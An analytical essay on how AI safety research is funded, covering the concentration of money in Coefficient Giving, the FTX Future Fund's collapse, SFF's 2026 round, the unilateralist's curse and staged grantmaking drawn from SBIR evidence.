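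Evaluations' 68% share was so high partly because other technical grants had fallen, from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024. If those other grants had stayed at their 2022 level, evaluations would have received only about a quarter of the money. The analysis sorted most grants by name alone, and its author expected some errors. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) says it committed $168 million in 2024 to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding together, so the 68% applies to only about a sixth of that total.

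According to Longterm Wiki, Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical research made roughly $40 million available across its 21 areas. According to Ohio State University's *Event Recap*, Schmidt Sciences offered $300,000 to $1 million per award in 2026 for interpretability methods that detect and steer deceptive behaviour in language models. Coefficient Giving's award to Resolution, which plans both theory and experiments, is nearly 15 times the 2024 projection for all technical grants outside evaluations, though the award may cover several years.

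Coefficient Giving awarded almost $300 million in total to Resolution, Redwood Research and Epoch AI, much of it for work other than evaluations, so very large awards can add to the variety of topics studied. But a topic that depends on one organisation is likely to be studied with less varied methods, because the same leaders decide what to try. Resolution's award includes a small regranting budget, partly for alignment research elsewhere, according to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. That budget could support other methods if Resolution is willing to fund people who disagree with it.

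Nobody seems to have published a breakdown by agenda of the much larger sums given in 2025 and 2026. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), for instance, finds that 86% of SFF's money went to AI but does not divide that share by agenda. The best recent substitute is a count of publications. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an Arb Research project funded by Coefficient Giving, lists papers and posts under 74 agendas. The table gives totals of the review's entries, excluding its separate lists for AI companies.

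| Group of agendas | Papers and posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding and controlling current models' behaviour | 222 | 29% |
| Interpretability | 202 | 26% |
| Evaluations | 183 | 24% |
| Theory | 65 | 8% |
| Systems of several AIs or people | 62 | 8% |
| Using AI to supervise or explain AI | 25 | 3% |
| Designs meant to be safe from the start | 13 | 2% |

By this measure, evaluations did not dominate the field in 2025. The most active quarter of the agendas accounted for about half of the papers and posts, a lower concentration than the 70% Madsen found for funding among British topics. The comparison is loose because Arb Research's reviewers drew their own categories and counted publications rather than money. Attacks on current models make up almost a third of the entries under evaluations, and a different reviewer might have put them elsewhere. A commenter also reported invented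 titles in one section, but that section had only three entries.

The number of publications in a research area is a poor guide to how much effort goes into it. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that more than 500 people, mostly at AI companies, work on improving models' behaviour by repeatedly adjusting them. It lists only 18 papers and posts for that work, fewer than for attempts to control AI systems that may be hostile. Theory may also have a larger share of money than of publications. If most of Resolution's award pays for theory, that award alone could be more than a tenth of the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

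### The case for focus

Most of the 92 papers that Aagaard and colleagues reviewed favour spreading money more widely, but 28 of them are opinion pieces, comments or blog posts. Hicks and Katz offer the clearest defence of concentration in the review, arguing that funders spread money more evenly than researchers' publications and citations justify. However, past funding helps produce those publications, so they are not an independent measure of who deserves more.

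Variety has no value if the extra approaches are weak. In the table of examples, one good approach and nine weak ones have an 18% chance of at least one success, slightly below the 20% from putting all the money into the good one. Even when all the approaches are good, each new one adds less than the one before. If each independently has a 10% chance of success, the tenth raises the chance of at least one success by about four percentage points, and the twentieth by only 1.4. Beyond some number of approaches, the money would do more good as a larger award to one that already looks promising.

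Evaluations could deserve a large share of the money because other agendas depend on them. A researcher with a new training method, for example, needs a way to tell whether it makes a model safer. But the 2024 analysis raised the concern that evaluations might show when dangerous systems appear without stopping companies from building them. The value of evaluations therefore depends on whether companies and governments act on the results, and on whether other researchers have found safer alternatives. A funder that puts most of its money into evaluations can still choose teams that disagree about what to measure, so that one bad test does not mislead every team.

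## Dependence on one dominant funder

A varied field can narrow quickly if one organisation pays for most of it and then changes its mind. In AI safety that organisation is Coefficient Giving, which by Manifund's figures gave about 72% of the listed money in 2025 and will give about 54% in 2026.

### The effective number of funders

The Herfindahl index, a standard measure of concentration, is the sum of the squares of each funder's share of the money, *H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + …. A single funder gives *H* = 1, and four equal funders give 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. The inverse, 1/*H*, is the effective number of funders, meaning the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same index.

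The table applies this to the bulletin of 1 November 2026. The last group's squares are calculated funder by funder and then added.

| Funder | Share in 2025 | Squared | Expected share in 2026 | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 72.2% | 0.522 | 54.0% | 0.292 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0% | 0 | 13.5% | 0.018 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 10.6% | 0.011 | 10.8% | 0.012 |
| SFF | 6.2% | 0.004 | 3.5% | 0.001 |
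| Macroscopic | 5.3% | 0.003 | 5.4% | 0.003 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | – | 5.4% | 0.003 |
| All others | 5.7% | 0.001 | 7.5% | 0.001 |
| Herfindahl index | | 0.541 | | 0.330 |
| Effective number of funders | | 1.85 | | 3.03 |

Coefficient Giving's 72% share determines nearly all of the 2025 result. The square of that share alone is 0.52, so the effective number of funders could not have exceeded 1.92 even if the other 28% had come from thousands of separate donors.

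Some of the inputs are weak. Astralis's giving is counted as zero in 2025, although it gave out more than $30 million in its first 18 months. If it gave $20 million of that in 2025, the effective number for the year would be 1.98. Many smaller funders are missing, and together they could matter a good deal. An extra $100 million from 50 donors giving $2 million each would raise the 2025 figure to about 2.6. Double counting makes less difference. Dropping BlueDot Impact, which passes on some of Coefficient Giving's money, lowers the 2026 figure only from 3.03 to 3.00.

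Most of the apparent improvement since 2025 depends on two uncertain forecasts, one for the OpenAI Foundation and one for Longview. The foundation's $250 million is Manifund's estimate. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", a programme that also covers defences against biological and cyber attacks. Without the foundation, the effective number of funders for 2026 is 2.4 and Coefficient Giving's share is 62%. If Longview also gave only $75 million, its total for all causes in 2025, the effective number would be 2.1.

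### One fortune behind several funders

Counting organisations also overstates the number of independent donors. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Meta co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, has no staff and works through Coefficient Giving. The couple have given away more than $5 billion through the foundation, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) puts their wealth at $20 billion.

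In 2026 Moskovitz also supplied $29 million (46%) of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main round. He planned to give about $5 million through the first round of Lightcone Commons, according to its founder, Oliver Habryka (*Lightcone Commons*, 2026). If all of Coefficient Giving's money came from the couple, they would have supplied 56% of the 2026 total, and grouping the money by donor would lower the effective number from 3.03 to about 2.9.

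Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. The letter does not give the amount for AI safety. If other donors supplied a fifth of Coefficient Giving's AI money in 2026, the couple's share would be about 45%.

The overlap has little effect on the index because SFF and Lightcone Commons are small, but it still matters to applicants. Both have their own evaluators, so a project that Coefficient Giving rejects may still win some of Moskovitz's money through them. They would help much less if his fortune collapsed or he lost interest in AI safety, because they would lose money at the same time as Coefficient Giving.

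Funders also share some evaluators and advisers. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz was a recommender in SFF's 2026 round and is an evaluator for Lightcone Commons. Caleb Parikh is also an evaluator there, advises the Transformative AI Fund and manages another fund. JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme. An applicant who fails to convince one of these people may face the same objections at another funder.

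### The argument for a second large funder

Jack Lewars, who advises major donors, argued in 2026 that two funders the size of Coefficient Giving would be better than one twice as large. He was writing about several causes, including global health. He expects staff and founders of AI companies to have more than $37 billion to give away. Lewars acknowledges that he has an interest in the question. His advisory firm, Ultra Philanthropy, and the small global health fund he manages could both gain if donors spread their money more widely.

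Lewars says that one programme officer's decision can determine whether an organisation survives, and he has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient Giving would think. He considers a field too concentrated when no other funder could replace a grantee's main funder. By that test, AI safety is very concentrated. Redwood Research is to receive more than $35 million a year from Coefficient Giving, about as much as SFF gave to all its recipients in 2025.

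A second large funder could take over if the first one left, but it would not necessarily share the cost while both were active. *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), a critique by one of SFF's recommenders, notes that Good Ventures is often happy for flexible donors to skip the organisations it fully funds and support good projects it won't fund. Dividing grantees this way makes sense for the funders, but it leaves each grantee with one main source of money.

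Splitting a grantee's budget between two funders would make the grantee less likely to lose all its funding but more likely to lose some. Suppose each funder has a 10% chance of dropping the grantee in a given year. If two funders each pay half the budget and decide independently, the chance of losing everything falls from 10% to 1%, but the chance of losing at least half rises from 10% to 19%. The average loss is 10% of the budget in both cases. The grantee is better off only if it can survive on half its budget long enough to find a replacement funder.

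Lewars also argues that a dominant funder's blind spots become the field's. In 2024 Good Ventures declined to fund research on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration, although staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had wanted to explore it. Longview has had a private fund for the subject and Macroscopic supports work on AI welfare, but both are far smaller than Coefficient Giving. The example supports Lewars's argument, but the gap came from the donor's preferences rather than the grantmakers' judgment, so a second organisation with the same donor might have had the same gap.

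A dominant funder's slow periods affect the whole field. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team gave $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, after what the CEO described in a letter as a slow start. If Coefficient Giving gave 20% less than expected in 2026, the difference would be $200 million, about as much as SFF and the seven smaller funders in Manifund's table together expect to give.

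Lewars argues that one organisation cannot assess a $100 million grant and a $100,000 grant equally well, because they need different checks and different speeds. This is a less convincing case for a second funder the size of Coefficient Giving, because that funder would have the same problem. Specialist funders for small and medium-sized grants would help more, and AI safety already has some. Lewars also recommends these, and suggests that existing funders giving tens of millions a year could grow.

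His last premise is that a dominant funder shapes what everyone else works on. Organisations plan around its priorities, and smaller funders tend to follow its assessments. Coefficient Giving recognises part of this danger, and its CEO warns against treating grantees almost as subcontractors in the funder's own plan. The CEO says that funding anything above a fixed standard leaves grantees more room to use their own knowledge. Coefficient Giving's call for proposals on benchmarks tilted its technical grants towards evaluations in 2024, which suggests that its choices can have a large effect on what gets funded.

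Lewars adds that Coefficient Giving could not spend the new money quickly enough. As a rough rule, he doubts that any large grantmaker can more than double its giving in a year. Coefficient Giving's funding for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding more than doubled in 2025 and is on course to do so again in 2026. But the organisation as a whole grew by just over 50% in 2025, and it cannot sustain the AI programme's growth rate for long without many more staff.

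### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund is the clearest case of a large funder failing. The founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid for the fund, which supported AI safety and other work on risks to humanity's long-term future. It opened in February 2022 and by the end of June had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million, by its own count. In November FTX went bankrupt. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it probably could not honour many of its commitments.

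These figures show the scale of the fund, but not how many grantees lost money. Some grantees had already received everything the fund promised them, others had more than one grant, and the fund kept making grants after June. Not all of the money went to AI safety. The Long-Term Future Fund also raised its bar for funding around that time, so some applicants had fewer alternative sources of money.

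Recipients also risked having to return grants they had already been paid. FTX's bankruptcy estate tried to recover money for the exchange's customers and creditors, and Effective Ventures, a pair of charities that housed several effective altruism projects, agreed to return about $27 million. The estate also sued Lightcone Infrastructure, Habryka's organisation, which had been running its own grant programme, Lightspeed Grants. The lawsuit was one reason Lightcone did not continue the programme.

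Lewars points out that FTX supplied only a fairly small part of the money for the causes he discusses, and that losing Coefficient Giving would be much worse. That seems right, but the Future Fund was a large new funder that made the field less dependent on Open Philanthropy. Adding funders makes it more likely that at least one will fail, though each failure does less damage. New funders reduce the overall risk most when their wealth comes from different sources and when they pay grants promptly or set the money aside.

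### The 2026 SFF round

SFF's 2026 round is a better test of whether a smaller funder can serve as a backup. The round nearly doubled SFF's giving, but the review process had problems. Recommenders had about 200 proposals to consider, up from about 120 in 2025, and SFF asked each of them to spend about 30 hours on the whole round. One recommender wrote in *SFF is very suboptimal* that they had not read a single application in full and that they thought several colleagues lacked the experience or information to judge applications well. The recommender also wrote that SFF's rules on funding advocacy confused applicants.

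Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which runs the rounds, replied that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 proposals and divided the work among themselves. It also pointed out that Speculation Grants had already delivered over $8 million in April and May. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the specific criticisms but remained positive about SFF overall. He had taken part in four rounds and still felt short of time.

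SFC's vetting of proposed grants later created a more serious problem for independence. SFC can decline to facilitate a grant if it thinks the possible harm outweighs the benefit, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026). It asked its panel of outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 grants before deciding which to block. In September its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged that the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from evaluators, and that some grants the evaluators had recommended had not gone ahead. Three days after announcing the results, SFF also withdrew its recommendation for the researcher John Wentworth because it objected to his public statements.

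The round had two donors and 12 recommenders, but every grant still had to pass through one company, SFC. SFC had reason to be cautious because it takes responsibility for the effects of the grants it facilitates, but applicants who counted on SFF's variety of evaluators may not have expected a further check. The timing also made it hard to use another funder as a backup. SFF announced its recommendations on 30 September, more than five weeks after applications closed for the first round of Lightcone Commons. Anyone who waited for SFF's answer before applying there had to join the second round, which closes in December.

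### The case for one large funder

An established funder has experience that new ones lack. Coefficient Giving has made AI safety grants for more than a decade and can compare a proposal with hundreds of earlier ones, including some that looked unpromising. It gave $250,000 in 2019 to the student project that became MATS, which now trains around 100 researchers per cohort. A new funder would probably make worse decisions at first, as Lewars concedes. He thinks the long-term benefits outweigh the worse early decisions, but that view is harder to accept if very powerful AI may arrive within a few years.

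New funders would also compete for the same scarce grantmakers. Michael Belinsky, who led Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. By November, Schmidt Sciences had not named a successor as director of its AI institute or announced awards from two calls whose decisions were due that summer. His departure may not have caused the delay, but losing even a few people may slow a funder's work. New funders will add more capacity if they recruit from other fields than if they hire from Coefficient Giving.

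One organisation can also save on overhead, because it needs only one legal team and one payment system. In 2006 Warren Buffett promised most of his giving to the Gates Foundation instead of building his own foundation. Lewars considers this a missed chance to create a second large funder and notes that Buffett has since stopped giving to the foundation. But Buffett's change of mind does not show that the money would have done more good elsewhere.

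Several funders can share many of these costs without sharing decisions. Lightcone Commons charges its funders 3% to handle checks and payments, plus 2% for evaluators. On $45 million, these fees would total $2.25 million, before any discount for the largest donors. Habryka also designed the platform to prevent duplicate funding. When two funders want to support a project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets, up to the amount that both want to give.

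Suppose one funder with a $10 million budget wants to give a project up to $100,000, and another with a $5 million budget wants to give it up to $150,000. The larger funder pays two thirds of the first $100,000, or about $67,000. The smaller funder pays the other third and the next $50,000, or about $83,000 in total. The project gets $150,000 instead of the $250,000 it might have received if neither funder had known about the other.

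Coefficient Giving itself wants more funders. In 2024, when it was called Open Philanthropy, it described its heavy reliance on one donor as a structural risk, and it has since expanded the team that works with other donors from two people to ten. It has said that it can usually recommend AI safety grants to outside donors that are two to five times as cost-effective as the least promising ones Good Ventures funds. If so, there must be some very good projects that Good Ventures cannot or will not support.

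Donors who answer that call by giving through Coefficient Giving make the field less dependent on one fortune but even more dependent on one group of grantmakers. Those who follow some of Coefficient Giving's advice but employ their own evaluators also reduce the dependence on one fortune, and they add independent judgment, though they need more staff.

### More funders and harmful projects

In 2016 the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a problem they called the unilateralist's curse. When several people can each take an action alone, it goes ahead if even one of them thinks it is worthwhile. The most optimistic person therefore decides for everyone, even though that person may have misjudged the effects. Likewise, a harmful project can get funded if just one funder overestimates its value. In AI safety, researchers on such a project might publish a method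 that makes dangerous systems easier to build.

If each funder approves a harmful project with probability *p*, and *n* funders decide independently, the chance that at least one approves it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. More funders also make a good project more likely to find support. The table assumes that each funder approves a harmful project 5% of the time and rejects a good one 30% of the time.

| Independent funders | Chance that a harmful project gets funded | Chance that a good project gets no funding |
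|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 30% |
| 2 | 10% | 9% |
| 3 | 14% | 3% |
| 5 | 23% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 40% | under 0.001% |

Adding a second funder does much more good than adding a tenth. Suppose ten good proposals arrive for every harmful one, and the funders have enough money for everything they approve. Going from one funder to two then adds 2.1 good projects and about 0.05 harmful ones. A harmful project would have to do about 44 times as much harm as a good one does good to cancel the gain. Going from two funders to ten adds only 0.9 good projects but 0.3 harmful ones, so a harmful project would have to do only three times as much harm as a good one does good.

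This fits Lewars's reply to the objection. He wants a handful of large, professional funders and expects fewer than 15 of comparable size, since there is not enough money for a hundred. But judging by the numbers, even 15 could be too many for research with serious potential for harm. Funders that think alike would reduce the danger, because they would tend to reject the same harmful projects, but they would also be more likely to miss the same good ones.

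Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people in this position share information and give weight to each other's judgment. Funders could do this by requiring a second approval for risky projects. With ten funders, the chance that at least two wrongly approve the same harmful project is about 9%, compared with 40% for at least one. At least two would still almost always approve a good project. With only two funders, however, the rule would leave 51% of good projects unfunded, so it is best reserved for projects that could do serious damage.

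SFF and Lightcone Commons handle this tradeoff differently. SFC's power to block SFF grants protects against one recommender's mistake, but gives one company the final decision. On Lightcone Commons, no funder or evaluator can veto another's grant, although Habryka's organisation can refuse to handle the payment itself. This protects unpopular projects but increases the risk of the unilateralist's curse. The platform encourages evaluators to share their assessments, which should help if they take critical ones seriously.

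### Money from AI companies and their staff

Most of the new money that could counterbalance Coefficient Giving comes from the companies whose products AI safety researchers study. Lewars thinks only the AI companies' co-founders, the OpenAI Foundation and a trust connected to Anthropic could match Good Ventures' resources. Mowshowitz expects other donors to emerge when Anthropic and OpenAI go public and their staff can sell their shares.

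OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs the OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience team. The foundation also owns a stake in OpenAI and would lose money if research it supported led to rules that reduced the stake's value. It may still fund such research, but an organisation that audits OpenAI or campaigns for stricter rules could damage its credibility by accepting the foundation's money. The foundation is therefore not a real alternative to Coefficient Giving for those organisations, however much it gives.

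Individual donors vary more. An employee who still holds shares has a financial interest in the company's success and may be reluctant to embarrass colleagues. A former employee who has sold their shares has less to lose and may know a lot about which safety problems companies neglect. Either might still favour the kind of research they did at work. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic, so these questions apply to established donors too.

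Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees and says that no single donor dominates its funding. Outsiders can easily check the ban on industry money, but it also excludes employees who want to fund criticism of their own industry. Coefficient Giving announced in October 2026 that when it and Good Ventures invest in AI and biosecurity companies, they will by default donate their shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that they have no financial interest in companies affected by the policy work they fund. The policy does not cover where other donors get the money they give through Coefficient Giving.

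Even donors who never interfere with research could all lose money at once. Suppose four funders each give $250 million a year, which makes the effective number of funders four. If three of them hold their wealth in AI company shares and the price halves, their giving might halve too, cutting the total from $1 billion to $625 million. Donors can reduce this risk by selling shares early and putting the proceeds into a foundation with varied investments. FTX's donors had not done this, and their fund failed within days of the company's collapse.

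## Small first awards followed by larger ones

In staged funding, a funder makes many small awards, looks at the results, and gives larger awards to the recipients whose work went well. The small awards pay for some research, but their main purpose is to help the funder learn which projects deserve more money.

### An example with 100 projects

Suppose a funder has $10 million and 100 projects that look equally promising. Ten are very good, but nobody can tell which. If the funder picks ten at random and gives each $1 million, on average one will be very good.

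The funder could instead spend $5 million on 50 first awards of $100,000, then give $1 million each to the best five recipients. On average, five of the 50 will be very good. If the first awards identify the very good recipients perfectly, all of them get $1 million when there are exactly five. Some rounds will have fewer than five, and in rounds with more, only five can get $1 million, so the average over many rounds is about 4.4 very good recipients with large awards.

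In practice, some very good projects start badly and some ordinary ones start well. In the table, five of the 50 projects are very good, and the funder picks at random among the projects that look promising after the first award.

| Chance that a very good project looks promising | Chance that any other project does | Very good projects that get $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 5.0 |
| 80% | 5% | 3.2 |
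| 80% | 10% | 2.4 |
| 60% | 20% | 1.3 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.5 |

If the first awards reveal nothing, the funder does half as well as it would with ten blind awards, because it has spent half its money on the first awards. It matches ten blind awards when a very good project is 2.25 times as likely to look promising as any other. This comparison counts the research from the first awards as worthless, which is too harsh. Noise also changes how the funder should divide its budget. If very good projects have an 80% chance of looking promising and others have a 10% chance, 40 first awards and six large ones would reach 2.8 very good projects instead of 2.4.

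A first award can also be too short. The Howard Hughes investigators in Azoulay and colleagues' study outperformed their peers only after four or five years, so a one-year trial would not have shown their advantage. Longer first awards cost more, but if each cost $200,000, the funder could make 33 and still afford three large awards. Those 33 could include about three very good projects, which is better than making 50 cheaper awards that provide little information.

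Staging takes time and staff as well as money. The funder in the example makes 55 awards instead of ten, has to assess 50 sets of results, and starts its large awards later. If half of the projects its reviewers picked at the outset would be very good anyway, staging would gain it nothing, because ten large awards would fund five very good projects immediately.

### Evidence from small firms

The best causal evidence comes from economist Sabrina Howell's research on the US Small Business Innovation Research program. Eleven federal agencies use the program to fund technology firms in two phases. The legal limits are now $305,000 for Phase 1 and $2 million for Phase 2, according to Issues in Science and Technology (2026). When Howell studied the program at the Department of Energy, Phase 1 paid up to $150,000 for about nine months of proof-of-concept work. Winners could then apply for a Phase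 2 award of up to $1 million over two years.

*Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) used the department's confidential rankings of applicants. Officials ranked the firms in each competition without knowing how many would win, and a separate office set the number. A competition had about 11 applicants and one or two winners. Howell compared firms just above the cut-off with those just below it, as Bol and colleagues did with applicants for Dutch grants.

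A Phase 1 award roughly doubled a firm's chance of raising venture capital. An earlier version of the study, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), found that this chance rose from 10% to 19%, and that the chance of earning any revenue rose from 52% to 63%. A later report to the department, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy and Fossil Energy SBIR Programs* (Howell, 2019), found that winners went on to have about 2.5 times as many citation-weighted patents as comparable losing applicants.

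Howell thinks the money helped because it paid for tests that showed investors whether a technology worked. Oscilla Power, a wave energy firm, won a Phase 1 award in May 2011 to test prototypes and raised $1.6 million from investors that November. Investors could learn little about a firm's quality from the award itself, because the department's rankings did not predict which firms would later succeed. This resembles the example above, in which nobody can recognise the very good projects in advance.

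The awards mainly benefited newcomers. Among firms up to two years old, winners filed 12 times as many patents in the next three years as comparable unsuccessful applicants, while the effect on older firms was not statistically significant. Each previous award from the department reduced the effect on weighted patents by about 20%.

Phase 2 achieved much less per dollar than Phase 1. Among firms that had not won before, it roughly doubled weighted patents for nearly seven times the money, and Howell found no significant effect on employment, payroll, revenue or wages. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on Phase 1 because each competition had too few Phase 2 applicants to compare firms around the cut-off. Howell instead compared winners with losers without adjusting for rank. If the department picked the better firms, this would make Phase 2 look more effective than it was.

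However, many of the most successful firms never applied for Phase 2. About 37% of Phase 1 winners did not apply, and 19% of these had raised venture capital within two years, compared with 8% of those who did apply. Firms majority-owned by outside investors were ineligible, and others found the paperwork too burdensome once they had private money. The results therefore provide little evidence about what a large second award would have done for the firms that did best early on.

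In 2012 the department spent $112 million on 111 Phase 2 awards. Howell calculates that the same money would have paid for about 750 more Phase 1 awards and multiplied the program's effect on weighted patents by about 2.5. She seems to have treated multipliers as numbers of patents, but redoing the calculation with the average patent counts gives a similar answer. Howell does not recommend abolishing Phase 2, partly because the prospect of a larger award attracts firms to Phase 1.

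Phase 1 awards can also be too small. In the appendix to *Financing Innovation*, Howell reports that awards of $100,000 in 2008 and 2009 raised a company's chance of getting venture capital by about nine percentage points, while awards of $150,000 in the next two years raised it by 18. The extra $50,000 may have paid for more convincing tests, but conditions for investors could also have changed between those years.

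Small awards do not always work. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of US Air Force awards from the same program. Awards for ideas that firms proposed themselves led to more commercial innovation and more military use of the technology. Awards for products that the Air Force had specified had no positive effect on new technology. One such product was a replacement for silver paint on aircraft, according to NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*.

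### How far this applies to research

Howell's results support small early awards more than staging as a whole. They are encouraging for AI safety because many of its applicants are also newcomers. Some projects, such as building a software tool or a test of a model's behaviour, can produce something like a prototype within nine months, but work on a mathematical theory of how AI systems generalise probably cannot.

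AI safety differs from the energy program mainly in who can fund work after an early success. An energy firm with a working prototype can turn to investors who expect to profit from it, but a safety research group usually has to find another philanthropist, and a single philanthropist provides most of the money. Large second awards are therefore more necessary in AI safety, and the energy program's weak Phase 2 results are a poor reason to avoid them.

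Investors also provide a check that philanthropy lacks, since they lose their own money if they misjudge a firm. Patents and revenue are imperfect measures of a firm's work, but AI safety has no measures as convenient, so a funder has to read the research to know whether a first award went well.

### Stages in AI safety

The table shows the main steps available in late 2026, using Manifund's bulletin.

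| Programme | Size of award | Purpose | Decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot rapid grants | up to $20,000 | Small projects, events and travel | 5 days on average |
| BlueDot career transition grants | up to $200,000 | People moving into full-time work | 12 days on average |
| BlueDot seed grants | $20,000–$200,000 over 6–12 months | New projects and organisations | about 4 weeks |
| Manifund, including regrants | up to $500,000 | Public proposals | sometimes days |
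| SFF Speculation Grants | no published range | Fast money, and entry to SFF's main round | no figure |
| Project Tailwind, pre-seed | $200,000–$2 million | New organisations | no figure |
| Project Tailwind, seed | $2 million–$20 million | New organisations | no figure |
| Project Tailwind, scale | $20 million to over $200 million | New organisations | no figure |

BlueDot Impact offers to introduce its seed grantees to Coefficient Giving and Longview, so a project could in principle go from a few thousand dollars in funding to many millions. BlueDot also runs a five-day incubator that offers up to $200,000 to founders whose pitch it backs, paid within two weeks if they make good progress. Two weeks is probably too short to judge the quality of the research, though it may show whether a founder works quickly.

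Speculation Grants are a different kind of first stage. Receiving one guarantees an applicant a place in SFF's next main round. The people who approve these grants have a combined budget of about $20 million, up from $4 million when the programme began. SFF published its 2026 main round recommendations just over five months after the deadline, so the round's evaluators could have seen only a few months of work funded by a Speculation Grant received around the deadline. In such cases, the evaluators probably learned more from the grant about one informed person's opinion of the application than about results.

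Manifund also gives regrantors small budgets first and larger ones later. According to its fundraising post, with $2 million for 2026 it would give 10 to 15 people $100,000 each at first, then more to those who make exciting grants. With $5 million, it would give $200,000 to each of 15 proven regrantors and $50,000 to each of 20 others. This is a cheap way to try out new grantmakers, but a year is a short time to judge them if their grants take several years to produce results.

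Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind in September 2026 for founders of new AI safety organisations. Its funding tiers take their names from venture capital, where investors usually put in more money as a company proves itself. But Coefficient Giving also wants to make large awards from the start when it is confident, and cites its $160 million award to Resolution as an example. A large first award saves time if the funder's judgment is right, but if it is wrong, the funder will have spent far more than $100,000 by the time it finds out.

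### Manifund's claim about Timaeus

Part of Resolution had been funded before this award, because the research group Timaeus had merged into it. Four Manifund regrantors gave Timaeus its initial funding, $143,000, in August 2023. Manifund argues that this grant alone paid for its whole regranting programme, which had cost $5.2 million. It treats the grant like an investor's stake in a start-up and estimates that the stake would have grown 53-fold, to $7.6 million, by the time of the Resolution award.

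The argument comes from the same fundraising post. The $7.6 million is notional because Manifund received nothing from the Resolution award that it could grant again, whereas a venture fund can use the profit from one success to cover its failures. The award is also partly conditional. If the stake's value is proportional to the award, counting only the unconditional $108 million would reduce the $7.6 million to $5.1 million, slightly less than the programme cost.

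A larger problem is that the estimate measures later funding instead of research. The $160 million shows that Coefficient Giving expects good work from Resolution, which is some evidence in Timaeus's favour. But that money is the cost of the work, and Resolution could spend it all without making AI any safer. It is also unclear how much the first $143,000 contributed to the later funding. Timaeus might have found other donors in 2023, and Resolution's leader, Geoffrey Irving, might have won a large award without Timaeus.

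Manifund's post describes six successes and no failures, though it links to a list of all the grants. Manifund argues that a few successes can prove the programme's value because giving is "hits-based", meaning that a few grants produce most of the benefit. That may be true, but any large set of grants will contain some successes. If one new project in 100 eventually attracted a very large award regardless of who funded it first, about two of Manifund's 201 projects would have done so.

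Some of the smaller cases are more persuasive. In October 2023 a regrantor paid Rob Long $7,200 for five weeks of research on AI consciousness, time he would otherwise have spent applying for jobs. A year later he founded the research organisation Eleos AI. The small award plausibly changed what he did. Apollo Research, another of the six, already had $2 million from other funders when Manifund's regrantors gave it $335,000, and Manifund acknowledges that this makes the case less exciting.

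Manifund could test its claim with a design like Howell's. Each year its regrantors could rank proposals, fund the clear favourites, and draw lots among the borderline ones. A few years later, outside experts could judge the work of the borderline winners and losers without knowing who had received grants. This would show what the grants added to borderline projects. But Manifund funds only about 150 projects a year, so it might take many years to detect a difference in rare, very large successes.

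### Gaps between stages

The amounts in the table overlap, so the gaps have more to do with eligibility and timing. A four-person research group that has existed for two years and needs $600,000 a year has outgrown BlueDot's grants and Manifund's usual range, but it does not qualify for Project Tailwind, which is for new organisations. As of November 2026, Coefficient Giving's other open calls were mainly for training, events and similar work, and Schmidt Sciences had no open call in AI safety, according to Manifund. The group could still apply to SFF, Lightcone Commons or the GTR AI Safety Fund, or wait for a larger funder to notice it.

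Having to apply for the next award too early can defeat the purpose of a first one. Someone with a six-month seed grant who needed more money from a round as slow as SFF's in 2026 would have to apply within the first month, before having any results, so the next funder would be judging another application. Faster rounds would help, as would a first-stage funder that reserved some money to extend its most promising grants while recipients applied elsewhere.

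Someone also has to examine the results of the small grants. BlueDot had made 1,276 grants by November 2026. Reviewing the results of each for five hours would take 6,380 hours, or more than three years of one person's work. Many of these grants paid for travel or events and don't need such a review, but a funder has to look at some of its small grants to learn from them.

### Equal shares for everyone

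Staged funding still requires someone to choose the recipients. Vaesen and Katzav (2017), in *How much would each researcher receive...?*, examined the alternative of giving every qualified researcher the same amount without competition. They divided the government money that universities win competitively by the number of junior and senior faculty, then multiplied by five to cover a common project length of five years. The last column shows what would remain after each academic had hired PhD students and postdoctoral researchers at current rates.

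| Country | Equal share over five years | Left for travel and equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | $507,000 | $160,000 |
| United States | $599,000 | $418,000 |
| United Kingdom | $364,000 | $143,000–$227,000 |

Vaesen and Katzav tested the objection that equal shares would be too small to be useful. Their figures are fairly good evidence against it for an average academic in the Netherlands or the United States, but weaker for Britain, where some of the money already pays faculty salaries. Costs also differ widely between fields. When Vaesen and Katzav adjusted the Dutch shares for this, an academic in an expensive field got $715,000 and one in a cheap field got $290,000.

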